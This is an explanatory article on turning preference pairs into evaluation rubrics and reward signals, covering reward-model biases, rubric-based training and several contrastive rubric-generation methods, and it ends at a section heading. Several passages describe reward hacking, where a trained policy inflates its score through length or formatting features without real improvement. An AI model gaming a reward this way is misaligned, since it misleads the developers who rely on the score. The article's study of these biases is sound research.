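# Deriving Evaluation Rubrics and Hard Constraints from Preferred and Rejected Model Responses

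## Preference labels, reward models and rubrics

Deriving rubrics from preference data is a way to recover, in writing, the reasons people or models judged one language-model response better than another. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their final behaviour from comparisons in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The dataset usually records which response won but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, shorter or better laid out. Researchers now show such comparisons to a language model and have it write criteria that would explain the choice, then use those criteria to judge and train other models.

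### From pairs to a score

Rubrics are derived from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes rankings by humans, by automatic checks against a known answer and by other language models. The labels therefore don't always reflect human judgement, which matters for any claim that a derived rubric captures human values.

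No developer can pay people to compare every response that a model produces during training. The conventional substitute is a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. That number serves as the training signal for the policy, the language model in training. Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

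$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimise the average of $\log(1 + e^{r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})})$ over all the pairs.

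*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a reward model scored a wrong answer above a correct one. The model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy that incorrectly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" got 4.47. A third explanation repeated the error, added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer has about a 50% chance of beating the first wrong one, while the 0.18 gap gives the longer wrong answer a 54.5% chance of beating the correct one. That preference is slight, but it gives a policy trained against the reward model a constant incentive to add the clause.

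### What a single number leaves out

The number 4.66 does not show that length was responsible for it. One can guess this here because the responses are nearly identical, but ordinary pairs differ in dozens of ways. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricBench* that this opacity invites reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through a feature that merely correlates with quality, without improving.

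Such features enter through the training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a dataset behind several popular reward models. When only one response used list-like formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. The team then built pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. The 89.5% figure overstates the models' error, because people in the same test also liked structure, and the models contradicted the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They contradicted it more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that exclamation marks and bold text can also attract reward.

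Length bias in reward models is difficult to correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. All five showed a length effect, but in different directions. An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it so heavily that they could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The score mixes length with correctness in unknown proportions, which is a bigger problem than a preference for long answers.

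### Rubrics, criteria and judges

A rubric is a list of separate written criteria for judging responses to a prompt, or to a kind of prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the word comes from education. With language models, the rubric generator is the model that writes the rubric, and the judge is the model that applies it. A judge can work pointwise, scoring each response on its own, or pairwise, comparing two side by side. Evaluators like these are usually tested on preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which they pick the response labelled as chosen, with 50% expected from guessing.

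Criteria are either hard rules or principles. A hard rule, or hard constraint, such as "stay under 200 words", is mandatory, and a response either meets it or does not. A principle, such as "explain the idea clearly", names a quality that a response can have to varying degrees.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both. A prompt asks for a vivid and unique character, with strong imagery and creative language, in fewer than two paragraphs. Response A, labelled as preferred, is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. Response B, the rejected one, starts with a fierce young woman, breaks off into a new paragraph that reads like a quiz question about characters, and then breaks again.

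Two judge models without a rubric, RRM-7B and JudgeLRM, both chose B. RRM-7B asserted that both responses kept within the limit, which is false, and praised B for its detail. JudgeLRM found B more vivid. These are models that write out their reasoning before the verdict, so explanation in free prose was no protection. The OpenRubrics system, Rubric-RM, first generated eight criteria:

| | Criterion, in summary | Type |
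|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes a vivid and unique character | Hard rule |
| 2 | Uses strong imagery and creative language | Hard rule |
| 3 | Stays under two paragraphs | Hard rule |
| 4 | Uses language rich in sensory detail | Principle |
| 5 | Uses original expressions | Principle |
| 6 | Keeps a consistent tone | Principle |
| 7 | Remains cohesive and focused | Principle |
| 8 | Avoids unnecessary elaboration | Principle |

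The judge checked the third criterion first because it was the easiest to verify, found that response B violated it, and chose response A. The first two criteria count as hard rules because the prompt requires them, even though no program could check whether a character is vivid.

This is a single case that the researchers picked to show their system at its best, so it illustrates the idea but proves little. The generator wrote the list from the prompt alone, without seeing either response. It had been trained on rubrics from contrastive rubric generation, in which a language model writes criteria by comparing better and worse responses to the same prompt.

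### How rubrics became rewards

Rubrics were first used for evaluation. Researchers began using them as a training signal in 2025, prompted by the great success of reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and assign a reward. No such program exists for medical advice. Preference-based reward models could supply the reward instead, but they had the surface biases described above and needed large numbers of comparisons.

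Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed a middle way in July 2025. For roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts they had a strong model read a reference answer and write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. A judge then checked a response against every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

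Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one of each, a response that meets all but the optional criterion scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. A second variant, which gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, worked slightly better.

They trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (16 in this case), and each receives a reward. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, developers don't need to train an extra network to estimate one, as older methods do, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025)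 explains.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings alone. The margin over a judge that could consult the reference answer was much smaller, so part of the advantage probably came from the reference rather than the rubric format. Rubrics can also have the length problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which responses grew longer under GRPO with rubric rewards. In that work, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them.

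In the same month, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a second approach in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They generated checklists of yes/no questions for 130,000 user instructions. In their preferred procedure, a model looked at responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. A judge then scored two responses from the policy on every item, with help from small programs where a question allowed an exact check. The response with the higher weighted average became "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the team kept only the 40% of pairs with the widest gap on at least one item.

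These pairs were used for direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced this method, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Checklists were the only method Viswanathan and colleagues compared that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The paper's title is still too strong, because Skywork, a conventional reward model, beat the checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, though it made the policy worse at following precise instructions.

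Both teams had machines write their criteria, mainly because of cost. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation. Few developers can repeat that in law and finance, let alone for every request a chatbot might receive.

Model-written rubrics can also work about as well as rubrics written by physicians. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench prompts, rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for the physicians' rubrics. Without the reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. A rubric generator seems to do better with some evidence of what a good response looks like. Preference pairs provide such evidence, and many developers already have large numbers of them. Unlike a reference answer, they also show what a worse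 response looks like.

### The benchmarks

Four of the common benchmarks in this area test evaluators, by checking whether a reward model or judge picks the right response:

- RewardBench, from Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), pairs chosen and rejected responses to chat, reasoning and safety prompts; its Chat Hard part supplied the character prompt above.
- RM-Bench sets correct responses against subtly wrong ones in several styles, so that the wrong one is sometimes longer or better formatted.
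- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response among four, so that guessing gets 25%.
- RubricBench has 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs, with rubrics that human experts wrote from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses.

A good score on such a test does not guarantee a good policy. Frick and colleagues, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Researchers therefore also test the trained policy directly:

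- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), has around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.
- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), has 500 demanding user prompts, on which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's.
- HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and a judge grades each response against the criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

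## Choosing the pairs of responses to learn from

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a preference label collapses all criteria into one comparison. How much a rubric generator can learn therefore depends heavily on which pairs it is given.

### One label, several explanations

Suppose a user asks when Alaska became a US state. Response A has 200 words under three headings. It mentions that the president signed the statehood act on July 7, 1958, and correctly gives 1959 as the year of admission. Response B is a single 40-word paragraph that mentions no dated events and wrongly answers 1912, the year Alaska became a territory. The rater chooses A.

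Correctness looks like the obvious reason, but the label fits three other rules equally well: prefer the longer response, prefer the one with headings, prefer the one that cites a date. A judge applying any of the four would pick A. More pairs from the same rater, on similar questions, narrow this down:

| Pair | Longer response | Response with headings | Response citing a date | Correct response |
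|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alaska) | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen | Chosen |
| 2 | Rejected | Rejected | Chosen | Chosen |
| 3 | Same length | Neither has any | Rejected | Chosen |

In pair 2 the rater preferred the shorter, plainer response, which rules out length and headings as the deciding rule. Pair 3 rules out the cited date. Length could still be one reason among several, because a rater who likes long answers but cares more about accuracy would have made all three choices. Detecting that preference would require pairs in which both responses are correct and only the length differs.

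Raters often prefer a response for more than one reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released about 40,000 comparisons for which, unusually, raters also wrote a sentence or two of justification. A keyword count linked 49.4% of the justifications to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to length or level of detail. With two smaller categories, the shares add up to well over 100%, so many justifications fell into more than one category.

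An example from OpenRubrics shows the same ambiguity. The prompt asks whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a significant financial venture, and requires a quote from a recent source with its publication date. Response A calls the technology promising and cites a study from March 2023. Response B answers yes and cites a report dated May 16, 2024. The benchmark labels B as better. The Rubric-RM judge chose B because A never explicitly took a position, whereas Liu and colleagues' commentary credits B's recent and verifiable source. Both explanations fit the label, so we can't tell from the label alone which is right.

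Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, warn that a model can turn a shallow difference into a plausible criterion and so reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. They count a difference as material if it affects factual correctness, reasoning or an explicit requirement, and treat length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. This is a sensible default, but the researchers chose it rather than deriving it from the labels. The HelpSteer3 guidelines told raters to favour answers with more readable formatting and to lean towards the shorter of two tied responses, so formatting or length was the real reason for some of those labels.

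### Pairs that leave fewer explanations

The most informative pairs differ in few respects. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the correct explanation and the first wrong one differ by a single word, so only that difference could explain why a rater prefers the correct version. But someone has to decide in advance which difference to introduce. Pairs like these can therefore confirm that raters dislike factual errors, but they won't reveal a quality that nobody thought of.

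Natural pairs differ in many ways at once, so it matters more that no surface feature predicts the label across the whole set. Wang and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in RewardBench, where the chosen responses to maths prompts put the final answer in a typeset box and the rejected ones put it after "# Answer". Anyone deriving criteria from those pairs could conclude that good responses box their final answers, and more pairs of the same kind would strengthen that conclusion.

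The same team trained two reward models from one base model, one on the English part of HelpSteer3 and one on the multilingual part. On RM-Bench, both picked the correct response about 85% of the time when both responses were concise. When the wrong response was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. Since the two models share a base, the difference most likely comes from the training pairs.

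### Who labelled the OpenRubrics data

Liu and colleagues assembled OpenRubrics from six existing sources, and the labels have very different origins:

| Source | Content | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | General prompts | GPT-4's scores: highest is chosen, lowest is rejected |
| Magpie | Synthetic prompts and responses from language models | No labelling rule given |
| Skywork-Preference | Combines existing datasets, including HelpSteer2 | People for some pairs, models for others |
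| Synthetic-IF | Prompts with checkable instructions | Programs: chosen if the response passes every check |
| MegaScience | Science questions | Two reward models: best against worst |
| Medical-o1 | Medical questions | Two reward models: best against worst |

Skywork-Preference is the only source that clearly contains labels from people, but Liu and colleagues also describe Synthetic-IF as "human preference judgments" and refer to "human labels" throughout their description of the filtering procedure. They are more accurate in their limitations section, where they acknowledge "inherited model judgments" and the biases that may come with them.

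A derived rubric explains the preferences of whoever or whatever labelled the pairs, so a rubric based on UltraFeedback explains GPT-4's preferences. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agrees with the reference labels on 86.0% of RewardBench, and that it tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. They also consider its labels better than those of early crowd-workers, so model labels aren't necessarily bad.

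For science and medicine, Liu and colleagues had several small models answer each question and used two reward models to rank the answers. A rubric derived from a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer describes the reward models' preferences, including any bias toward length or formatting. The rubric is easier to read than a score, but it may be no closer to what a doctor would value.

The programs that labelled Synthetic-IF are the most reliable source and also the narrowest. Each rejected response failed a check, so the reason for each label is known. But a program that counts words measures nothing else, and the chosen response may well be the worse written of the two. A rubric generator asked for principles will still write about some difference in style or clarity, even though that difference had no influence on the label.

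### Label noise and disagreement between raters

Labels can also be wrong, or record a preference that the rater doesn't firmly hold. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, rescored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so the remaining pairs are not all labelling errors. The team then built a new dataset from the five by filtering on both prompt quality and these scores. It was 30% smaller than the best of the originals but trained better models, so at least some of the removed data was probably noise.

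HelpSteer3 reports much higher agreement, but only for filtered data. Its weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.890. Three to five people rated each pair, but before calculating kappa, Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people disagree.

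People's own judgments are also inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of personalised answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In the 29 comparisons where they had originally called one response only slightly better, the figure was 58.6%, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where participants had marked one response as "much better".

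Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't express a preference. People asked to choose between responses will pick one even if they have no opinion or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is unusually hard to judge, though, and the researchers accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

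They also describe a problem that consistency checks cannot detect. Raters may each be consistent but define "helpful" differently, one as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Pooling their labels would produce a rubric that none of them would endorse.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated ratings and found that opinions often formed clusters or opposite camps. Random error would have scattered them around an average. If three raters prefer a warm answer and two prefer a blunt one, the majority label hides the split, and criteria derived from that label present the majority's taste as quality.

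### Best against worst, or two strong responses

Liu and colleagues mostly pair the best available response with the worst. The wide gap in quality makes the label more likely to be right, but the responses also differ in more ways, and the differences tend to be basic. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing two strong responses instead.

Their argument starts from what training does to a policy. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a setting that controls how tightly training holds the policy to its starting point, the ideal result of training is

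$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential shifts the policy towards the responses with the highest rewards. If the rewards of the original policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then after training the top-scoring tenth of those responses makes up 63% of the output and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. Because the trained policy almost never produces poor responses, mistakes in ranking them hardly matter compared with mistakes in ranking the best ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that orders only the best 10% correctly can bring the policy close to the best achievable result, even if it reverses the order of the rest.

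To test this, they had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from each prompt and then revise it after seeing two responses. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the most elaborate version, 16 leading models supplied the responses. The current rubric scored them all, GPT-4.1 revised the rubric to separate the top two, and the cycle repeated. The team then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO on each set of rubrics. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, and the last two columns give the rubrics' preference accuracy on pairs of stronger and weaker responses, with GPT-4.1's choices as the reference:

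| Pairs used to revise the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

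In one example of a rubric revision, two responses to a medical prompt both diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for urgent imaging, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion for it. Under the revised rubric, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The gains are substantial, though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria. The results only partly fit the theory, since diverse pairs produced the best policies but their rubrics were slightly less accurate on the stronger pairs than rubrics from four great pairs. Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a rubric did worse than chance.

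The advantage of strong responses may be specific to rubrics. When Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on great health responses instead of the policy's own, the win rate fell from 26.8% to 22.4%. They suspect that such a reward model picks up superficial features of the stronger model's writing, which a rubric can leave out.

The experiment doesn't directly test the OpenRubrics approach. A "good" pair was two responses from the same weaker model, not a best and a worst response. GPT-4.1 also revised the rubrics without preference labels, so it had to infer which differences were improvements. Learning from labelled pairs of strong responses requires labels for the comparisons where labels are least reliable. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from reward models and model judges match human ratings markedly less well when responses are of similar quality.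 A reasonable compromise is to use wide-gap pairs for the basic requirements and add strong pairs only where several raters agree on the winner.

### Auditing a dataset before extracting criteria

1. Record whether a person, a model or a program produced each label, and keep the groups apart. Don't derive principles from pairs that a program labelled.
2. For length, headings, lists and bold text, calculate how often the chosen response has more of the feature. If the longer response wins 70% of the time, "prefer the longer one" already has 70% preference accuracy. Add or upweight pairs in which the shorter one wins.
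3. Rescore the pairs with a reward model that had no part in labelling them. Read a sample of the conflicts before deleting any, because the reward model may be the one at fault.
4. Look at the individual ratings where they exist. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public datasets that have several per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Set aside pairs that split raters into camps.
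5. If the raters are still available, have them repeat a few dozen comparisons some days later. Drop the "slightly better" labels if they turn out to be unstable.
6. Take about 50 of the remaining pairs and write down every explanation that fits each label. Where two explanations keep appearing together, find or create pairs that separate them.

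## Writing criteria from a single pair

Once developers have their pairs, a language model turns each one into written criteria. This step is called contrastive rubric generation, and published methods for it differ mainly in what input the model receives. OpenRubrics appeared in October 2025, CDRRM in March 2026 and RIGHTDIFF in November 2026, and each later method restricts that input a little more.

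In an invented pair, both responses answer a user who writes, "Explain in under 80 words why water pipes burst in a freeze, and tell me what I can do tonight to prevent it."

- **Response A (chosen)** is one paragraph: "Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. The ice plugs the pipe, and pressure builds in the water trapped between the ice and the closed tap until the pipe splits. Tonight, leave the taps on outside walls dripping and open the cupboard doors under the sink so warm air reaches the pipes."
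- **Response B (rejected)** has two headings. Under "Cause" it states: "Water shrinks as it freezes, which pulls the pipe walls inward until they crack." Under "Prevention" it has three bullet points: have a plumber move exposed pipes, replace old copper with flexible plastic, and insulate the loft before next winter.

Both responses keep to the word limit. B gets the physics backwards, and nobody could carry out its advice tonight. It also uses headings and bullet points, which the user didn't ask for or rule out. The sample rubrics for this pair are invented too. They follow each team's published instructions, but a real model's output would differ in detail.

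### OpenRubrics: from differences to general principles

In OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues give GPT-4.1-Mini the prompt and both responses, marked as chosen and rejected. The instructions have three steps:

1. Extract every explicit requirement from the prompt, such as a length or format, and tag it as a hard rule.
2. List the concrete reasons why the chosen response is better. At this stage the model may mention the topic. The example in the instructions is that the chosen response correctly called Zeus a myth.
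3. Turn each of these observations into a principle that would apply in any domain. A criterion that names a fact, person, event or topic is invalid.

The model then merges overlapping criteria, checks the list against the instructions and prints it. For the pipe prompt, the result might be:

1. The response explains why pipes burst in freezing weather. [Hard rule]
2. The response recommends steps that the user can take tonight. [Hard rule]
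3. The response is under 80 words. [Hard rule]
4. The response gives a factually accurate explanation. [Principle]
5. The response traces the mechanism from cause to effect. [Principle]
6. The response gives advice that is specific enough to act on. [Principle]
7. The response presents its points in connected prose. [Principle]

All the hard rules come from the prompt, so a model could write them without seeing either response. Only the principles come from comparing the responses. The word limit is on the list because the prompt states it. Both responses meet it, but a 300-word answer from another model would break it. B's error about freezing is the most serious difference between the responses, but it can only produce a principle because the user never wrote "be accurate".

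Criterion 7 is weak because step 2 doesn't require evidence that the difference in formatting affected the preference. The prompt identifies the winning response and asks for all the reasons it won. Only the losing response has headings and bullets, so connected prose looks like a reason. OpenRubrics later filters out rubrics that lead a judge to the wrong response, but this one would pass because it favors A, which has connected prose.

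The ban on topics is also less strict in practice than as written. In the carbon capture example from OpenRubrics, the trained generator was under the same ban, yet it wrote a hard rule requiring the response to state whether direct air carbon capture is a significant financial venture. A rule copied from a prompt can hardly avoid the prompt's subject, so the ban mostly affects the principles.

Liu and colleagues also have a version for ranked lists. Where a dataset has scores for several responses to one prompt, they sort the responses into a strict order,

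$$y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_M$$

and an ordinary pair is the case $M = 2$. The model compares neighbours in the list, compares the top responses with the rest, and then abstracts as before.

Suppose there is also a response C, which keeps B's headings and advice but gets the physics right. If the ranking is A, C, B, then accuracy must have affected it, because C and B differ in nothing else. We couldn't have concluded that from A and B alone. A list with a middle response therefore provides some of the same information as the extra pairs in the Alaska example. It is still unclear whether the headings mattered, because A differs from C in both layout and advice. Liu and colleagues don't report whether lists produce better rubrics than pairs.

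### CDRRM: a profile of each response first

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind OpenRubrics, argue in *CDRRM* that writing a rubric in one step produces too many criteria. Most rubrics in the existing data they examined had at least seven. When they randomly deleted one to three criteria from the training rubrics and retrained the judge, its accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. But the judge may instead have learned to pick the winner without relying much on the rubric, in which case the test would be weak evidence that the criteria were redundant.

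Their method has two stages. In the first, a large model, Qwen3-235B, profiles each response separately. It picks the relevant dimensions from a list of eight: instruction following, content coverage, factual accuracy, format compliance, logical consistency, safety, conciseness and completeness. For each finding it records a status such as pass, partial or fail, a severity from 0 to 3, a claim that someone could check, a quotation from the response as evidence, and the part of the prompt that makes the finding relevant. The profiles of the two pipe responses might look like this:

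| Dimension | Response A | Response B | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Pass: "expands by about 9%" | Fail, severity 3: "shrinks as it freezes" | "why water pipes burst" |
| Instruction following | Pass: "leave the taps on outside walls dripping" | Fail, severity 3: "before next winter" | "what I can do tonight" |
| Conciseness | Pass: 53 words | Pass: about 40 words | "under 80 words" |
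| Format compliance | Pass: one paragraph | Partial, severity 1: headings and bullets | "Explain in under 80 words" |

In the second stage, the model writes a rubric from the two profiles, using as few criteria as it can. Every hard rule has to separate the two responses, and has to come from a severe failure in one or an important success in the other. The model adds principles only if the hard rules can't settle the comparison. A possible result:

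1. The response must describe correctly how freezing changes the volume of water. [Hard rule]
2. The response must include at least one measure that the reader can take the same night. [Hard rule]
3. The response must not add headings or bullet points that the user did not request. [Hard rule]

Here the hard rules come from the contrast between the two responses. B's physics error, which OpenRubrics could only turn into a principle, is now a hard rule. The rubric omits the word limit because both responses met it. The omission doesn't matter for judging this pair, and the trained CDRRM generator writes a new rubric for each pair. It would matter a great deal if developers reused the rubric to score new responses during training, because a 300-word answer would pass.

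The third rule shouldn't be there. The profiling instructions prohibit requirements that the prompt doesn't contain, and the severity is too low to justify a hard rule. But one of the examples Liu and colleagues publish has the same fault. A user requested an executive summary of a company's website. The rejected response was long, had headings and bullets, and broke off mid-sentence. The CDRRM rubric required a complete summary, which is reasonable, but it also banned unrequested headings and bullet points, which many executive summaries have.

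Part of the explanation may be that the output template reveals which response won. The instructions for the second stage tell the model not to assume that either answer is better because of a label, but the template has a field for the expected winner that is already filled in with "A". This suggests that the chosen response is always A at this stage.

Profiling makes the judge more accurate. Liu and colleagues had the same 8-billion-parameter model judge without a rubric, with rubrics from a generator trained on rubrics written in one step, and with rubrics from the full method. The table gives the preference accuracy for each. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from more than 49 everyday scenarios.

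| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| One-step rubric | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Profiles, then rubric | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

One-step rubrics helped on RewardBench but made almost no difference on RM-Bench, where wrong responses can be longer or better formatted than right ones. Profiling added 11.1 points on RM-Bench.

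One of the team's examples suggests why. A prompt specified a C++ function called `int_to_mini_romank`, and the rejected response left out the final "k". A one-step rubric covered the output and the syntax, which were fine in both responses, and the judge picked the wrong response. The CDRRM rubric required the exact name. A model that has to quote the prompt and the response side by side is more likely to notice a missing letter.

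The comparison doesn't prove that the quotations caused the difference, because the full method is also designed to produce shorter rubrics. Accuracy also measures only whether the verdict is correct, not whether a rule like the ban on headings belongs in the rubric.

### RIGHTDIFF: criteria without sight of the responses

In RIGHTDIFF, Chen and colleagues are concerned that a model that sees both responses will form a preference first and then write criteria to defend it. To create training examples, they therefore split the work into four separate requests to a teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and leave the preference label out of all four.

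1. **Differences.** The teacher sees the prompt and both responses and lists up to six differences, including some in favour of each side. Each needs a short verbatim quotation from both responses and, if possible, the words in the prompt that it relates to. The teacher marks each difference as material or immaterial and may not name a winner. It has to list differences in length and formatting too, although they usually count as immaterial.
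2. **Rubric.** The teacher sees only the prompt and the list of differences. It writes two to five hard rules and at most two principles. Every hard rule must cite a material difference and quote the words in the prompt that require it. No rule may name the correct answer or mention either response.
3. **Evaluation.** The responses return, but the rubric is now fixed. The teacher compares them on one criterion at a time and records A, B or a tie.
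4. **Verdict.** The teacher weighs these results and picks a winner. A serious failure on a central requirement can outweigh several minor advantages.

Only after the fourth step do the researchers bring in the label. They discard the example if the verdict disagrees with it, or if a quotation doesn't appear word for word in the response. For the pipe pair, the first step might produce:

| | Difference | Words in the prompt | Status |
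|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: water "expands"; B: water "shrinks" | "why water pipes burst" | Material |
| 2 | A has steps for the same night; B has building work | "what I can do tonight" | Material |
| 3 | B covers long-term prevention; A does not | None | Immaterial |
| 4 | B has headings and bullets; A is one paragraph | None | Immaterial |

The second step would then give two hard rules:

1. The response must describe correctly what happens to water as it freezes. (From difference 1)
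2. The response must recommend at least one step that the reader can complete the same night. (From difference 2)

This time no criterion covers headings, because they were presented to the teacher only as an immaterial difference between the two responses, and nothing in the prompt supported a rule against them.

A model that sees both responses and the verdict can turn any feature that A has and B lacks into a criterion that favours A. Withholding the label removes the verdict, and hiding the responses stops the model from going back to them for more arguments. The model then has to use a list that it compiled before it was asked to pick a winner, and that list includes points for both sides.

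This protection is only partial. The teacher still sees everything in the first request and decides there which differences are material. If it already favors A, it can classify A's strengths as material and B's as immaterial. Requiring points for both sides is also a problem when one response is better in every respect that matters, because the teacher then has to find something to credit to the other, as in Difference 3.

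The isolation also applies only to the training data. The finished RIGHTDIFF judge lists differences, writes a rubric and reaches a verdict in a single pass, with both responses in view throughout. It relies on what it learned from the examples and from a reinforcement learning reward for finding the right differences. The paper's ablations vary that reward, so they don't measure how much the isolation contributes.

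Some independent evidence supports the reasoning behind it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judge models compare a summary written by a language model with one from an older extractive system. The judges saw the same texts with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or uninformative badges. The labels and badges influenced both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. The effect was much smaller when judges first had to write notes on each criterion with quoted evidence, then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not change.

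The labels in that experiment identified the source of each summary rather than the winner, so the result applies only indirectly to rubric writing. But a label that identifies the winner probably influences judgment even more than one that identifies the source.

### How general a criterion should be

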